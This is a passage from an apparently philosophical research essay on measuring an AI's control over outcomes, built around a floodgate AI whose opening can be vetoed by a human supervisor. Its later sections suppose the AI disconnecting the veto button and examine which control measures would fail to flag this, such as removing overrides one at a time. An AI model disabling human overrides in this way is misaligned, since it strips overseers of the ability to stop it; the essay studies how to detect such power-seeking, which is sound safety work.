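Woodward connects this preference with control. A poisoner who knows nothing about the victim's diet or health would do better with a poison that kills almost anyone than with one that needs special conditions, even if the second is deadlier when those conditions hold. His *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, on The Brains Blog, adds that people can apply knowledge of stable links to new situations. By contrast, someone who drops a sheet of paper from a tall building causes it to land on a particular spot,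 but learns very little about where to drop the next one.

At the floodgate, the claim "if the AI chooses 'open', the gate opens" fails during a veto or a power cut, while the claim "if the AI chooses 'close', the gate stays shut" never fails. Garrabrant's definition of control requires both, since the AI needs the first to ensure that the gate opens and the second to prevent it from opening. A measure of control therefore can't give extra weight to the first claim, in which the cause is present, although people do so when they judge causes.

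### Which changes of background count

No ordinary causal link holds under every change in background conditions. A thick steel barrier would have saved the bottle from Suzy's rock, so if all changes counted, stability would be as strict as worst-case control. Woodward counts only changes that are not too far-fetched and that matter to the subject being studied. Economists, for instance, care whether a generalisation would break down if consumers were given new information, but not that it would break down if consumers had brain surgery.

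A change can seem far-fetched because it is improbable or because it requires altering arrangements that are usually hard to alter. Woodward also thinks that adding something to a situation seems a larger change than taking something away. People discount the steel barrier because somebody would have to add it, but they take into account the loss of Billy's promise.

Changes in what people decide matter especially. In another example, Suzy is flying to bomb a target, and Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy, but many people hesitate to say he caused it, partly because Suzy might have changed her mind. Halpern and Pearl suggested that people would hesitate less if Suzy and the enemy were preprogrammed drones, and Woodward thinks this is probably right.

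He compares this with a gut bacterium that makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. Lactose works as Billy does, by disabling something that would have blocked the effect, in this case a protein that keeps the enzymes' genes switched off. Yet genetics textbooks say that lactose "controls" the enzymes. No human decision is involved, and natural selection has made the mechanism reliable in the conditions the bacterium usually meets.

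These guidelines conflict in the floodgate case. A veto would be an addition to what happens on a normal night, which suggests ignoring it when we judge how stable the AI's link to the gate is. But the supervisor is already at the console, so a veto needs only a different human decision, which suggests giving it heavy weight.

So stability still requires judgments about what is normal. Woodward accepts that some of his criteria depend on human interests, and he gives three replies to the worry that this makes them subjective. First, he is describing how people judge causes, so if their judgments depend on such interests, an accurate description has to include them. Second, people may largely agree about which changes are far-fetched. Third, anyone who is still worried can specify which changes they mean. Two people who disagree about whether a steel barrier is far-fetched can still agree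 that the bottle would not break behind one.

In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, a post on The Brains Blog, Joshua Knobe asks which changes in background conditions people consider. In the post's example, Samantha lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Her genes give her dark skin, so she never learns to read. Her illiteracy depends on her genes, but most people would deny that her genes caused it, because the link would disappear in a society without racism. People consider that alternative even if they are almost certain that the society will stay racist.

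Knobe explains this with a formula from his own research. The chance that someone thinks of a possibility x is roughly proportional to

F(x) × e^(V(x)/t),

where F(x) is how frequent the person believes x to be, V(x) is how good it would be, and t sets how much goodness matters (the smaller t is, the more it matters). Suppose someone gives a society without racism a frequency of 0.01 and a value of 5, gives a racist one 0.99 and 0, and has a t of 1. The two products are about 1.48 and 0.99, so this person thinks of the society without racism 60 per cent of the time.

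Woodward agreed that moral norms influence which changes people consider, and that this makes normality and stability hard to separate. But he maintained that once someone has picked a change, whether the link would survive it is an objective matter. This seems right, and it makes stability a better starting point for engineers than a causal judgment that already includes norms. They can test what the gate does in a power cut, then argue separately about whether power cuts should count.

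Comparing the stability of two links can also be difficult. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, point out that the comparison is easy if one link holds in every background where the other does and in some others too. If the two sets merely overlap, there may be no answer without a way to measure how many backgrounds each contains and how important they are. For example, if one floodgate works in a power cut but not in ice, and another does the reverse, neither is plainly more stable.

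Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which one causal claim can be more stable than another. Suppose Mary has a gene that causes people to take risks, and she went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" holds in more circumstances than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", which holds only if there is a bungee site nearby and the person can pay for a jump. They call this breadth. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is also more stable than "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease", but it is no broader, since only low-density cholesterol causes the disease in either case. It is more stable because it specifies a condition that the other claim leaves out, which they call guidance.

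Anyone measuring an AI's control has to distinguish breadth from guidance. If a gate has a backup generator, the AI can control the gate in more backgrounds, which is a gain in breadth. Changing the claim "the AI controls the gate" to "the AI controls the gate when the power is on and nobody vetoes" adds guidance. The longer claim is more stable and more useful, but adding the conditions doesn't let the AI do anything new.

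### Experiments on stability and responsibility

Stable actions usually succeed more often, so people who seem to care about stability might only be responding to the chance of success. Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (2020), and kept the overall chance of success equal in the last three.

In the first experiment, participants watched a player throw a dart at a board. A computer then rolled one, two or three dice, with more dice for darts nearer the centre, and the player won if the total was at least six. One die gives a 17 per cent chance of winning, two give 72 per cent and three give 95 per cent. Half the participants rated how responsible the player was for the result, and the other half rated how much the player caused it.

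When players won, both ratings rose with the number of dice. Ratings were 0.75 standard deviations higher with three dice than with two, and 0.60 higher with two than with one. Each number of dice corresponded to two rings on the board, and hitting the inner ring rather than the outer one made no significant difference. This suggests that participants were not simply rewarding accurate throws. But adding dice increased both the number of winning combinations and the chance of winning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of stability from that of probability.

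The second experiment used animated free kicks in football. Some players bent the ball around a moving wall of defenders, which works wherever the defenders are. Others shot straight at the wall and scored only if a gap opened. Participants either watched sample kicks or read the success rates, which were the same for both techniques, and then rated how responsible and praiseworthy the player was for a goal. Players who bent the ball got higher ratings, though the effect was much weaker when participants read the rates.

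The third experiment described job candidates facing an exam on either algorithms or cryptography, with the topic announced only that morning. A candidate who had not studied had a 30 per cent chance of passing. Studying changed the chances as follows:

| Preparation | Chance if the exam is on algorithms | Chance if it is on cryptography | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days on both topics | 50% | 50% | 50% |
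| Three days on cryptography only | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Five days on both topics | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Five days on cryptography only | 30% | 90% | 60% |

If the two topics are equally likely, three days of study raise the chance of passing by 20 percentage points on average, however the candidate divides the days between them. Average control is therefore the same for every division, and only its stability differs.

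The exam turned out to be on cryptography, and candidates who had studied only cryptography had a better chance of passing it than those who had studied both topics. Yet among candidates who passed, those who had studied both topics received an average responsibility rating of 69.8 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for those who had studied only cryptography.

The fourth experiment repeated the third, but half the participants rated how far the candidate's studying had caused the result. Studying both topics again raised ratings of responsibility for passing, but it lowered ratings of how far studying had caused the pass, from 76.4 to 63.6.

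| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the more stable action on ratings for success | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Darts and dice | 102 | responsibility and causation both higher | 0.36 |
| 2a. Free kicks, watched | 22 | responsibility higher | 0.41 |
| 2b. Free kicks, described | 20 | responsibility higher, not significant | 0.13 |
| 2c. Free kicks, described again | 46 | responsibility higher | 0.09 |
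| 3. Exam | 20 | responsibility higher | 0.40 |
| 4. Exam, responsibility | 30 | responsibility higher | 0.23 |
| 4. Exam, causation | 30 | causation lower | 0.29 |

The effect size is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors. Grinfeld and colleagues summarise their results as showing that stability raises judged responsibility but not judged causal strength. This describes the fourth experiment, but in the first, where stability and probability rose together, both ratings went up.

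They explain the difference by proposing that people judge responsibility from the agent's position before the outcome, when the candidate didn't know which topic would come up, but judge causal strength using what they know about the actual background. When the topic was cryptography, spending three days on cryptography alone raised the chance of passing by 40 points, while dividing the time raised it by only 20.

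Earlier experiments by other researchers fit this explanation. Participants read about imaginary lizard-like animals called zelmos, whose antennas became sore after they ate a certain plant. In one version, the effect depended on whether a zelmo drank fresh or salty water. Participants who didn't know which water a zelmo had drunk were less willing to say that the plant had made its antennas sore, even though the plant's average effect was the same as in the version where the effect didn't depend on water. Because they didn't know the actual background, they had to consider all the possible ones.

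The evidence is suggestive, but the samples are small, and the effect was weakest in the largest sample that read stated success rates. Grinfeld and colleagues concede they can't rule out that participants thought candidates who covered both topics were more capable. They had also expected stability to matter more when a person, rather than a computer, chose the exam topic, as Woodward's emphasis on human decisions would suggest. When the head of recruitment switched the topic, candidates got less credit overall, but the effect of stability did not grow significantly, and a sample of twenty students is too small to settle whether it grew at all.

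### General, specific and masked abilities

The exam ratings concern people who had already passed, but anyone deciding whether to connect an AI to a floodgate needs to know what it *could* do, which is a question about ability. A tennis player with no racket still has the general ability to play, but lacks the specific ability, which requires an opportunity to use it.

A general ability has to show over a range of attempts, because someone can fail once despite having the ability or succeed once without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses. The golfer can make putts like that, so the miss is a counterexample to the simplest theory of ability, on which being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime and still lacks the ability to hit it.

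A condition may also block an ability without removing it. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it would not break if someone struck it. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the glass's fragility. They call a condition a *fink* if it removes the property just when the property would show, such as a device that would turn the glass to steel the moment before a blow. A veto masks the AI's ability to open the gate, while a safety switch that disconnected the AI as soon as it began to choose "open" would be more like a fink.

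Some philosophers conclude that people keep an ability even when something masks it, preventing its use. Randolph Clarke objects that this leaves out whether the action is up to the person. If something would stop me from acting, and I have no say over its presence or its effect, then it isn't up to me whether I act, however capable I am. Clarke's objection implies that if a veto is certain, an AI keeps its general ability to open the floodgate but does not control whether the gate opens. A safety assessor should record both facts. The AI could open the gate if the veto failed, whereas an AI that had never learned to work the gate would not pose that risk.

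Romy Jaster's theory, in a simplified version, allows for occasional failures: someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to act. *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) likewise treats control as a matter of degree, and Shepherd later measures it by a success rate across well-selected circumstances. Both approaches resemble average control and leave open which situations are relevant or well selected.

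Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, argues that what someone can do in "normal circumstances" doesn't always settle whether they have an ability. In one example, four people can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. The normal conditions for memorising cards, if there are any, are probably those of official competitions, which are usually held in near silence. None of the four can memorise a pack in silence, yet each can clearly do something that most people can't.

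Kittle answers that an ability is incomplete until someone specifies the hypothetical circumstances for testing it. Margot's ability covers a wider range of circumstances than any of the others', while Mary's and Marty's cover different ranges, neither broader than the other. Blanchard and colleagues make the same point about nested and overlapping backgrounds.

On Kittle's account, people can't gain impressive abilities just by choosing easy circumstances. A mediocre tennis player could beat a grand slam champion who was anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts that this is a real ability, which a complete beginner would lack, but denies that it is the ability to beat a grand slam champion. Similarly, an AI may have the ability to open the gate while the supervisor is asleep. A safety report should include this ability and state that condition.

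### Ranking the backgrounds

We can start with the most normal circumstances and add less normal ones until control fails, instead of choosing one set. We can rank the circumstances using the normality ordering from theories of actual causation, but it needs one change because those theories count only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Woodward likewise measures how far a change departs from the actual circumstances.

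A measure of capacity can't use the actual situation as its standard in this way. If we counted only backgrounds at least as normal as tonight's, the AI would have full control over the gate on a normal night but none during a power cut, because we would then have to count power cuts. This may fairly describe the AI's specific ability on each night, but its general capacity should not depend on whether the power is out. The ranking therefore has to begin with the most normal background, regardless of which background actually holds.

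The graded measure has three steps:

1. List the backgrounds and rank them from most to least normal, putting equally normal ones on the same level.
2. Keep only the top level, and ask whether the agent can both ensure and prevent the outcome.
3. Add the next level and ask again, continuing until the answer is no or the list runs out.

The result is the lowest level at which control survives, together with the background that ends it. There is at most one such cut-off because, as with Cartesian frames, adding a background can destroy control but not create it. Control that fails at one level therefore also fails at every lower level.

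This measure combines published ideas, but nobody appears to have published the combination. The ranking comes from Halpern and Hitchcock, extended here to conditions that come from outside their models, such as the power supply. Keeping some backgrounds and dropping the rest is the operation Garrabrant calls assuming. The question of how far a link holds as backgrounds change comes from Woodward. The theories of Jaster and Shepherd are similar, but they use a success rate over a single set of situations instead of a ranking.

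At the top level, the measure equals conditional control over normal backgrounds. If the agent keeps control all the way to the bottom level, it has worst-case control. A meteor would be near the bottom of the list and affect only the last step.

At the floodgate, it makes sense to rank the veto above the power cut, because vetoes are twice as common and the supervisor is there to use them. The top level contains only normal nights, when the gate follows the AI's choice, so the AI controls it. The next level adds the veto, which keeps the gate shut whatever the AI chooses, so this is the first level at which the AI loses control.

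An operator might prefer the reverse order, perhaps because the rules reserve the veto for nights when the AI has malfunctioned, while everyone expects an occasional power cut. The AI again has control only on the top level, but the power cut is now the first override to end it. The depth of the AI's control does not change, because either override alone keeps the gate shut.

The depth changes as well if somebody fixes one of the overrides. Suppose engineers install the backup generator, so that the gate obeys the AI even when the mains fail:

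| Ranking, from most normal | Gate as it is | Gate with a backup generator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal night, veto, power cut | one level, ended by the veto | one level, ended by the veto |
| Normal night, power cut, veto | one level, ended by the power cut | two levels, ended by the veto |

Average control rises from 0.97 to 0.98 under either ranking. In the graded measure, the generator deepens control only if power cuts are ranked as more normal than vetoes, while disabling the veto would deepen it only under the opposite ranking. Someone who ranks vetoes as more normal treats the human check as part of how the dam ordinarily works. The generator then does not deepen the AI's control, because the supervisor could already stop the AI in conditions more normal than a power cut.

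It helps to report results for ensuring and preventing separately. The AI can prevent an open gate on all three levels by choosing "close", but it can ensure an open gate only on the top level. If someone welded the gate shut, the AI could not ensure an open gate even on a normal night. The graded measure distinguishes these two gates, while a bare list of guarantees was the same for both.

Conditional control, calculated over all the backgrounds included so far, can also replace the yes-or-no answer at each level. With the veto ranked second, the figures for the gate as it is are 1, 0.97/0.99 = 0.98, and 0.97. With the power cut second, they are 1, 0.97/0.98 = 0.99, and 0.97. The last figure is always average control. This version keeps the probabilities, but it makes a rare absolute block look like a slight loss of control.

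The number of levels means little by itself. If the operator split "normal night" into dry nights and wet ones and ranked the dry ones higher, control would hold at two levels instead of one, though nothing at the dam had changed. Counting backgrounds has the same problem, since "power cut" could be split into "fallen line", "blown fuse" and "failed transformer". Naming the override that ends control is more informative, and that name doesn't change when someone divides the more normal levels more finely. The ranking also doesn't show how often each background occurs. A veto on the second level might happen on one night in three or one in a million, so an evaluator needs average control as well.

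An operator could still choose the ranking to suit a preferred result, but would have to do so openly. If nobody can justify ranking the veto against the power cut, the evaluator can leave them incomparable, as Halpern and Hitchcock allow. There is then no single depth, but the evaluator can still add each override to the normal nights separately. For the gate with a generator, the evaluator would find that the AI's control survives a power cut but not a veto.

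## Overrides held by people

The graded measure counts both a veto and a power cut as overrides because either one keeps the gate shut. But unlike a power cut, a veto is chosen by a supervisor who, like the AI, has options. From the supervisor's side, the AI's command is one of the background conditions. An analyst therefore needs a better reason to assume that there will be no veto than to assume that no meteor will strike.

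### Two choices and one gate

The argument against assuming the veto away runs as follows:

1. A veto is itself a power over the outcome, and someone other than the AI holds it.
2. A measure that treats the veto as absent credits that power to the AI.
3. So no single conditional figure shows how much power each party has.

The power is easiest to see in a table of both parties' choices on a night when the electricity is on:

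| AI's choice | Supervisor allows an opening | Supervisor vetoes any opening |
|---|---|---|
| Open | open | closed |
| Close | closed | closed |

The gate opens only if both the supervisor and the AI choose to open it, so either can keep it closed whatever the other does, but neither can guarantee that it opens. A meteor could also prevent an outcome, but nobody can choose whether it strikes.

If we delete the "vetoes" column, the AI's conditional control over the gate is 1, the same as for an AI with no supervisor. The calculation treats openings that depend on the supervisor's permission as if the AI could have opened the gate without it.

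We could also delete the bottom row instead, perhaps because the AI hardly ever chooses "close" when the river is high. The gate then opens exactly when the supervisor allows it, so the supervisor's conditional control is also 1. Each figure correctly describes what one party can do if the other cooperates. Neither shows that when they disagree, the party who wants the gate shut prevails.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the measure credits the AI with the supervisor's power. It does not do so if the analyst writes "provided that nobody vetoes" beside the figure. The problem arises when someone drops that condition and compares the AI's figure with another party's. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting what the AI can do if the supervisor goes along, what the supervisor can do if the AI goes along, and what each can guarantee even if the other opposes it.

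### Power without interference

Pettit's republican theory offers the best-developed case for counting a power even when nobody uses it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces the theory to the Roman view that a slave remained unfree however much latitude the master allowed. One agent dominates another's choice by having the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics may let the worker speak freely at election time, but the worker still speaks only with the employer's permission.

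Likewise, the AI at the floodgate can open the gate only because the supervisor permits it, even if the supervisor never refuses. The example uses only Pettit's analysis of power, so it doesn't imply that anyone wrongs the AI. Pettit regards domination as clearly objectionable when it affects a person's basic liberties, such as communicating with others or moving house.

Simpson's (2017) critique, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, discusses Pettit's example of a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. For Pettit, how likely the doorkeeper is to shut a door makes no difference to people's freedom, and neither do good intentions. A master who sincerely believes that interfering is wrong might still interfere out of weakness or malice, so Pettit requires a check from outside the master's will. He counts an internal obstacle only if it is disabling, as a phobia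 is.

On this account, a supervisor who promises never to veto keeps the power to veto until somebody disconnects the button. Likewise, training that makes the AI very unlikely to flood the valley does not remove its power to do so, unless the training leaves it unable to give the command.

A power to interfere with someone does not dominate them if they set its terms. In an example from Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, you spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give a friend your passport and ask them to return it only at a week's notice. If you ask for it on a Friday and your friend refuses, they are following your instructions.

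If the AI decides which openings to refer to the supervisor, the supervisor can block only the ones it refers. Such a veto is a poor check on the AI, even if the supervisor uses it every day.

Pettit also describes control held in reserve, which he calls "virtual". His *Three Mistakes about Doing Good (and Bad)* gives the example of a cowboy taking a herd of cattle to the railroad. He does nothing while the cattle walk the right way and steps in only when one strays. He controls where the herd goes through what he would do if needed. A heating system similarly controls a building's temperature partly through what it would do in other weather.

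Domination requires only that a supervisor *could* intervene, while virtual control requires that the supervisor *would* intervene when needed. A supervisor who could veto any opening but would let even a disastrous one through has domination without virtual control, which the town downstream depends on for its safety.

### The case for leaving unused vetoes out

Someone who only wants to predict the gate's position can ignore a veto that nobody will use. If the supervisor has allowed ten thousand openings and would allow the next ten thousand, the gate goes where the AI sends it. Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a similar view of personal freedom. As Moen describes it, you are free to do something as long as no one prevents you, even if someone else has the power to interfere.

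Simpson raises a more damaging objection, that too many people have unused powers. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could together overpower a slave. All three are kind, but the slave still depends on their goodwill, since two of them could change their minds.

Simpson then describes a young Dalit man, from the lowest group in the Indian caste system, drawing water from a shared village well. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker but not two. The villagers have all rejected caste and nobody wants to hurt him, but only their convictions prevent an attack. If unused power makes people unfree, then he is unfree, and so is everyone who lives near others who could join forces against them, including kings and generals.

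The dam example has the same problem, because a few townspeople could block the gate with a truck. Nearly any AI that operates machinery is subject to an unused human override of this kind. The supervisor is too, since the same people could block the way to the console. If we count every such possibility, nobody has secure control over anything, which is the same result as in the meteor example.

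One reply is to count only what a single agent could do alone. Simpson takes a test for this from Niko Kolodny, who suggested it without endorsing it. An agent passes if the interference would happen when that agent wants it and everyone else's will is held fixed as far as possible. No townsperson passes if moving the truck takes several people and the others are unwilling. The supervisor passes because one press of the button keeps the gate shut.

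Yet the AI also passes a version of the test. If we hold fixed the supervisor's willingness to allow an opening, the gate opens when the AI chooses "open". The test shows that both parties have power, but not how their power compares.

The test also gives the wrong answer if a veto needs two supervisors to press their buttons together. When neither is inclined to veto, neither could stop the AI while the other's will stayed fixed, so there is no veto by this test. But the pair could stop the AI tonight if they agreed to. It seems better to count them as one agent because, unlike the townspeople, they have a procedure for acting together and have practised it. This distinction isn't sharp, but it includes the two-person veto without including every crowd that might form.

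### Vetoes without knowledge or time

Pettit's own theory also excludes some unused powers. It requires the dominating party to know about its power, though the dominated party need not know about the domination. Someone unaware of having the means to interfere has only what Pettit calls a material power of interfering. A supervisor who has never heard of the veto button therefore has only a material power to veto, which the theory excludes even though the button works.

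A supervisor may know about the button but be unable to tell a dangerous opening from a safe one. This resembles the umbrella agent that couldn't see the weather. The supervisor can still guarantee that no dangerous opening happens, but only by vetoing every opening. Vetoing 2 per cent of openings at random would let about 98 per cent of the dangerous ones through.

Lack of time has the same effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes too little reaction time among the ways to lose control. Suppose it takes five minutes to check whether anyone is on the riverbank, but the gate releases a dangerous amount of water within one minute. The supervisor has to either veto the opening without checking or let it go ahead.

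In these cases, the AI is largely in charge. It decides which openings happen, and the supervisor can only stop all of them or gamble. The power to stop them all still has some value, for instance if the operator learns that the AI is faulty. But if the town needs regular openings to drain the river, the supervisor can't keep them stopped for long.

### What a low veto rate can mean

Suppose the floodgate's veto rate falls from 0.02 to 0.001 while the probability of a power cut stays at 0.01. The AI's average control then rises from 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 to 1 − 0.011 = 0.989.

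The AI has gained no abilities, and the supervisor still has the same button. Average control would have been 0.99 if an engineer had removed the veto altogether. The measure therefore barely distinguishes a supervisor who seldom vetoes from no supervisor. Average control is fine for forecasting ordinary nights, but it is a bad guide to whether anyone can stop the AI.

A low veto rate can have at least three explanations. The supervisor may be paying attention and agree with the AI, may be approving commands without checking them, or may be unable to act because the veto button is broken or the warning comes too late. The records look the same in all three cases until the AI does something it shouldn't.

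For example, suppose that the AI starts ordering dangerous openings. The probabilities below are invented, and they apply when the power is on:

| Why vetoes are rare | Chance that a routine opening goes ahead | Chance that a dangerous opening goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor agrees with the AI | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| The supervisor is inattentive | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| The supervisor cannot act in time | 0.999 | 0.999 |

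Only the supervisor who agrees has virtual control. Like the cowboy, this supervisor rarely acts because little goes wrong. The dam's operator could run drills to find out which explanation is right. The operator would disconnect the gate's motor, send the supervisor some dangerous commands among the routine ones, and record each attempted veto and whether it came in time. Few attempts would suggest inattention or poor information, while late attempts would show that the supervisor can't act quickly enough.

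The operator also needs to know which explanation is right before choosing a fix. A second supervisor might catch what an inattentive one misses, but would not help if the gate opens before either can respond. Slowing the gate would give supervisors time to respond, but would not make them more attentive.

The explanations can overlap. A supervisor without time to examine a command is partly unable to act, while one who trusts the AI may agree with it or may have stopped checking. A supervisor might also avoid using the veto for fear of trouble with the operator. Pettit's definition of interference includes attaching a penalty to an option, so this supervisor is not free to use the veto.

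A supervisor with a high veto rate may still exercise poor control by blocking safe openings and letting dangerous ones through. To judge virtual control, the operator needs to know what share of the dangerous openings the supervisor would stop.

### When people have lost control

Definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether they concern what people are able to do or what happens. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two official definitions. The one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models concerns people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because this definition is about ability, a broken veto matters even on nights when the AI behaves well. However, the word "reliably" leaves open which circumstances count, so it is unclear whether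 a supervisor who is asleep one night in ten has enough control.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This description also concerns ability, but it adds a condition about recovery. If the veto button failed tonight and an engineer could fix it by morning, the supervisor would have lost the ability that the EU code mentions but would still have a clear path to regaining control.

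The International AI Safety Report also separates active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) explains that in the passive kind, people delegate important decisions because of trust or competitive pressure. The decisions then become so complex or opaque that nobody can practically intervene, even though a supervisor may have a working override button throughout.

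Willing delegation doesn't show that people are still in control. Pettit makes a similar point with the slave contract of ancient Rome, which a foreigner might enter more or less voluntarily to live in the city. Consenting did not make the foreigner any less dominated afterwards. An operator who chose to hand control of the floodgate to an AI may likewise be unable to take it back, for example because nobody on the staff remembers how to run the gate.

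Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a developer no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. They reviewed 19 studies of the properties that could lead an AI to seek power and resist correction. They deliberately left out passive loss of control, so a regulator can't use their review to learn how often supervisors have stopped paying attention.

The *Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) puts more weight on what happens. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly, while persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They use these scales to distinguish three degrees:

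- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

This scheme accounts for people's ability to intervene under persistence, since a harm is easier to interrupt if someone has a working veto. But an AI that nobody can stop isn't at any of the three degrees if it has done no harm so far. Stix and colleagues use a separate term, "state of vulnerability", for a situation in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. An unsupervised AI at one floodgate is far too small a case for that term, but it is similar in that the danger exists before any harm occurs.

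Chin and colleagues start from people's goals rather than from the AI. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. In their example, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. If a software fault jams the floodgate so that neither the town nor the AI can move it, the town loses its ability to keep the valley dry, but the AI gains no control. One party's loss of control need not be another's gain, although the parties do compete in the case of the disputed veto.

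Under their definition, people in control must reliably get the results they want, such as a dry valley, and must also be able to change their goals. If the town decided to flood a meadow for wildlife and the AI ignored the request, the town would have lost some control even if the valley had stayed dry until then.

At the other extreme, a measure of control can leave out intervention. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model people who delegate every action to machines. A control problem arises when a machine fails to act in line with its user's preferences, either because its own preferences differ or because it is bad at pursuing them. For example, a driverless car might take the motorway when its passenger would prefer the road along the beach. The passenger in this model cannot brake or steer, but would have no control problem if the car had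 exactly the same preferences and always chose well.

Pettit's theory implies the opposite about that passenger, because the passenger depends on the car keeping the right preferences, as a slave depends on a master staying kind. Sourbut and colleagues ask whether delegation works, and their measure is reasonable for that purpose, but it can't show what people could do if the machine's preferences changed.

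Two cases at the floodgate show the differences. In one, the AI keeps the valley dry, but nobody can stop it or change its instructions. In the other, the supervisor has a working veto but falls asleep, and the AI causes a flood.

| Account | Nobody can stop the AI, but it behaves well | The veto works, but the supervisor sleeps through a flood |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | control lost | depends on what "reliably" covers |
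| International AI Safety Report | control lost if there is no clear way to restore it | control not lost, since the supervisor can wake up and use the veto |
| Stix and colleagues | no loss of control yet | deviation, or bounded loss if the damage is great enough |
| Chin and colleagues | partly lost, because people can't change the goal | lost, if such floods make a dry valley unreliable |
| Sourbut and colleagues | no control problem | control problem, because the AI acted against people's preferences |

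Both approaches are needed. An incident register should record what happened, because investigators need a record of the flood even though the veto worked. A regulator who wants to act before a disaster has to assess ability, because an AI that nobody can stop may have a perfect record. The regulator also needs evidence from drills, since a year without a flood or a veto would look the same whether or not the veto button was connected.

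## How the choice changes judgments of power-seeking

Suppose the floodgate AI disconnects the veto button. The supervisor can still press it, but the gate now follows the AI's command on every night without a power cut. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about outcomes. Most people would call disconnecting the button an example of it, but some measures of the AI's control don't change.

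### Disabling the veto

Disabling the veto raises average control only from 0.97 to 0.99. Conditional control over normal nights stays at 1, and the AI still has no worst-case control. The average rises so little because the AI's control increases only on vetoed nights, where it goes from 0 to 1, and these nights have a probability of 0.02.

A large change appears only if the analyst assumes there will be no power cut but still allows for a veto. That leaves two environments, a normal night and a night when the supervisor presses the button. Before the AI disconnected the button, it could not ensure an open gate in both. Afterward it can, so its control rises from none to full.

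The graded measure adds backgrounds, starting with the most normal, until control fails. If the AI disables the veto, the measure changes only if vetoes rank as more normal than power cuts. An operator who reserves the veto for emergencies might well choose the opposite ranking, and would then get no warning from the measure.

To find out whether an action removes a particular override, an analyst should keep that override, assume the others are absent, and compare the AI's control before and after the action. Each override needs a separate test. The result can mislead when two overrides do the same job. If two supervisors each have a button that stops the AI and the AI disconnects one, the test for that button shows the AI's control rising to full, although the other supervisor can still stop it. A test that includes both buttons correctly shows that a human check remains, but not that only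 one is left, so it makes sense to run both tests.

### Installing a generator

A useful test should not treat every improvement to the AI's equipment as an attack on human oversight. For example, the AI might leave the veto alone and have the backup generator installed instead.

| Measure | At first | Veto disabled | Generator installed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional control, normal nights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
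| Average control | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Worst-case control | none | none | none | full |
| Control with the veto kept and power cuts assumed away | none | full | none | full |
| Control with power cuts kept and the veto assumed away | none | none | full | full |

Average control rises in both cases, and the gains differ only because vetoes are twice as common as power cuts. If power cuts were more common, the generator would look like the greater gain in power. If we assume there are no power cuts but keep the veto, only the action against the veto increases control.

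The last column shows a problem with using worst-case control as an alarm. If the AI removes the overrides one at a time, it has no worst-case control until it removes the last one. Disabling the supervisor's veto would therefore give an AI full worst-case control if it already had a generator and none if it didn't, even though the supervisor loses the veto in both cases.

The generator also shows why analysts should classify overrides by who can use them. Suppose the supervisor's emergency plan is to cut the mains if the veto button fails. A power cut could then be caused by a fallen line or by a person at the switch. The generator defeats both kinds of power cut, so it removes the supervisor's standby override, even if its only purpose was to protect the AI against storms. An analyst who classified all power cuts as natural events would overlook this.

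### Robustness, resources and unknown goals

Whether the generator counts as power-seeking also depends on what "power" means. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, separate three notions that arguments about dangerous AI tend to run together:

- **Resource control power** is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions and movements. The President of the United States has a lot of it.
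- **Goal robust power** is being in a position to achieve a fixed goal in varying circumstances.
- **Goal agnostic power** is being in a position to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has. POWER is a formal version of this.

Their example of the second notion is two people travelling to an airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That person is more powerful because they can still reach the airport if circumstances change. Chess players likewise try to control the centre of the board before they can foresee how they will checkmate, because a strong centre helps against most of what an opponent might do.

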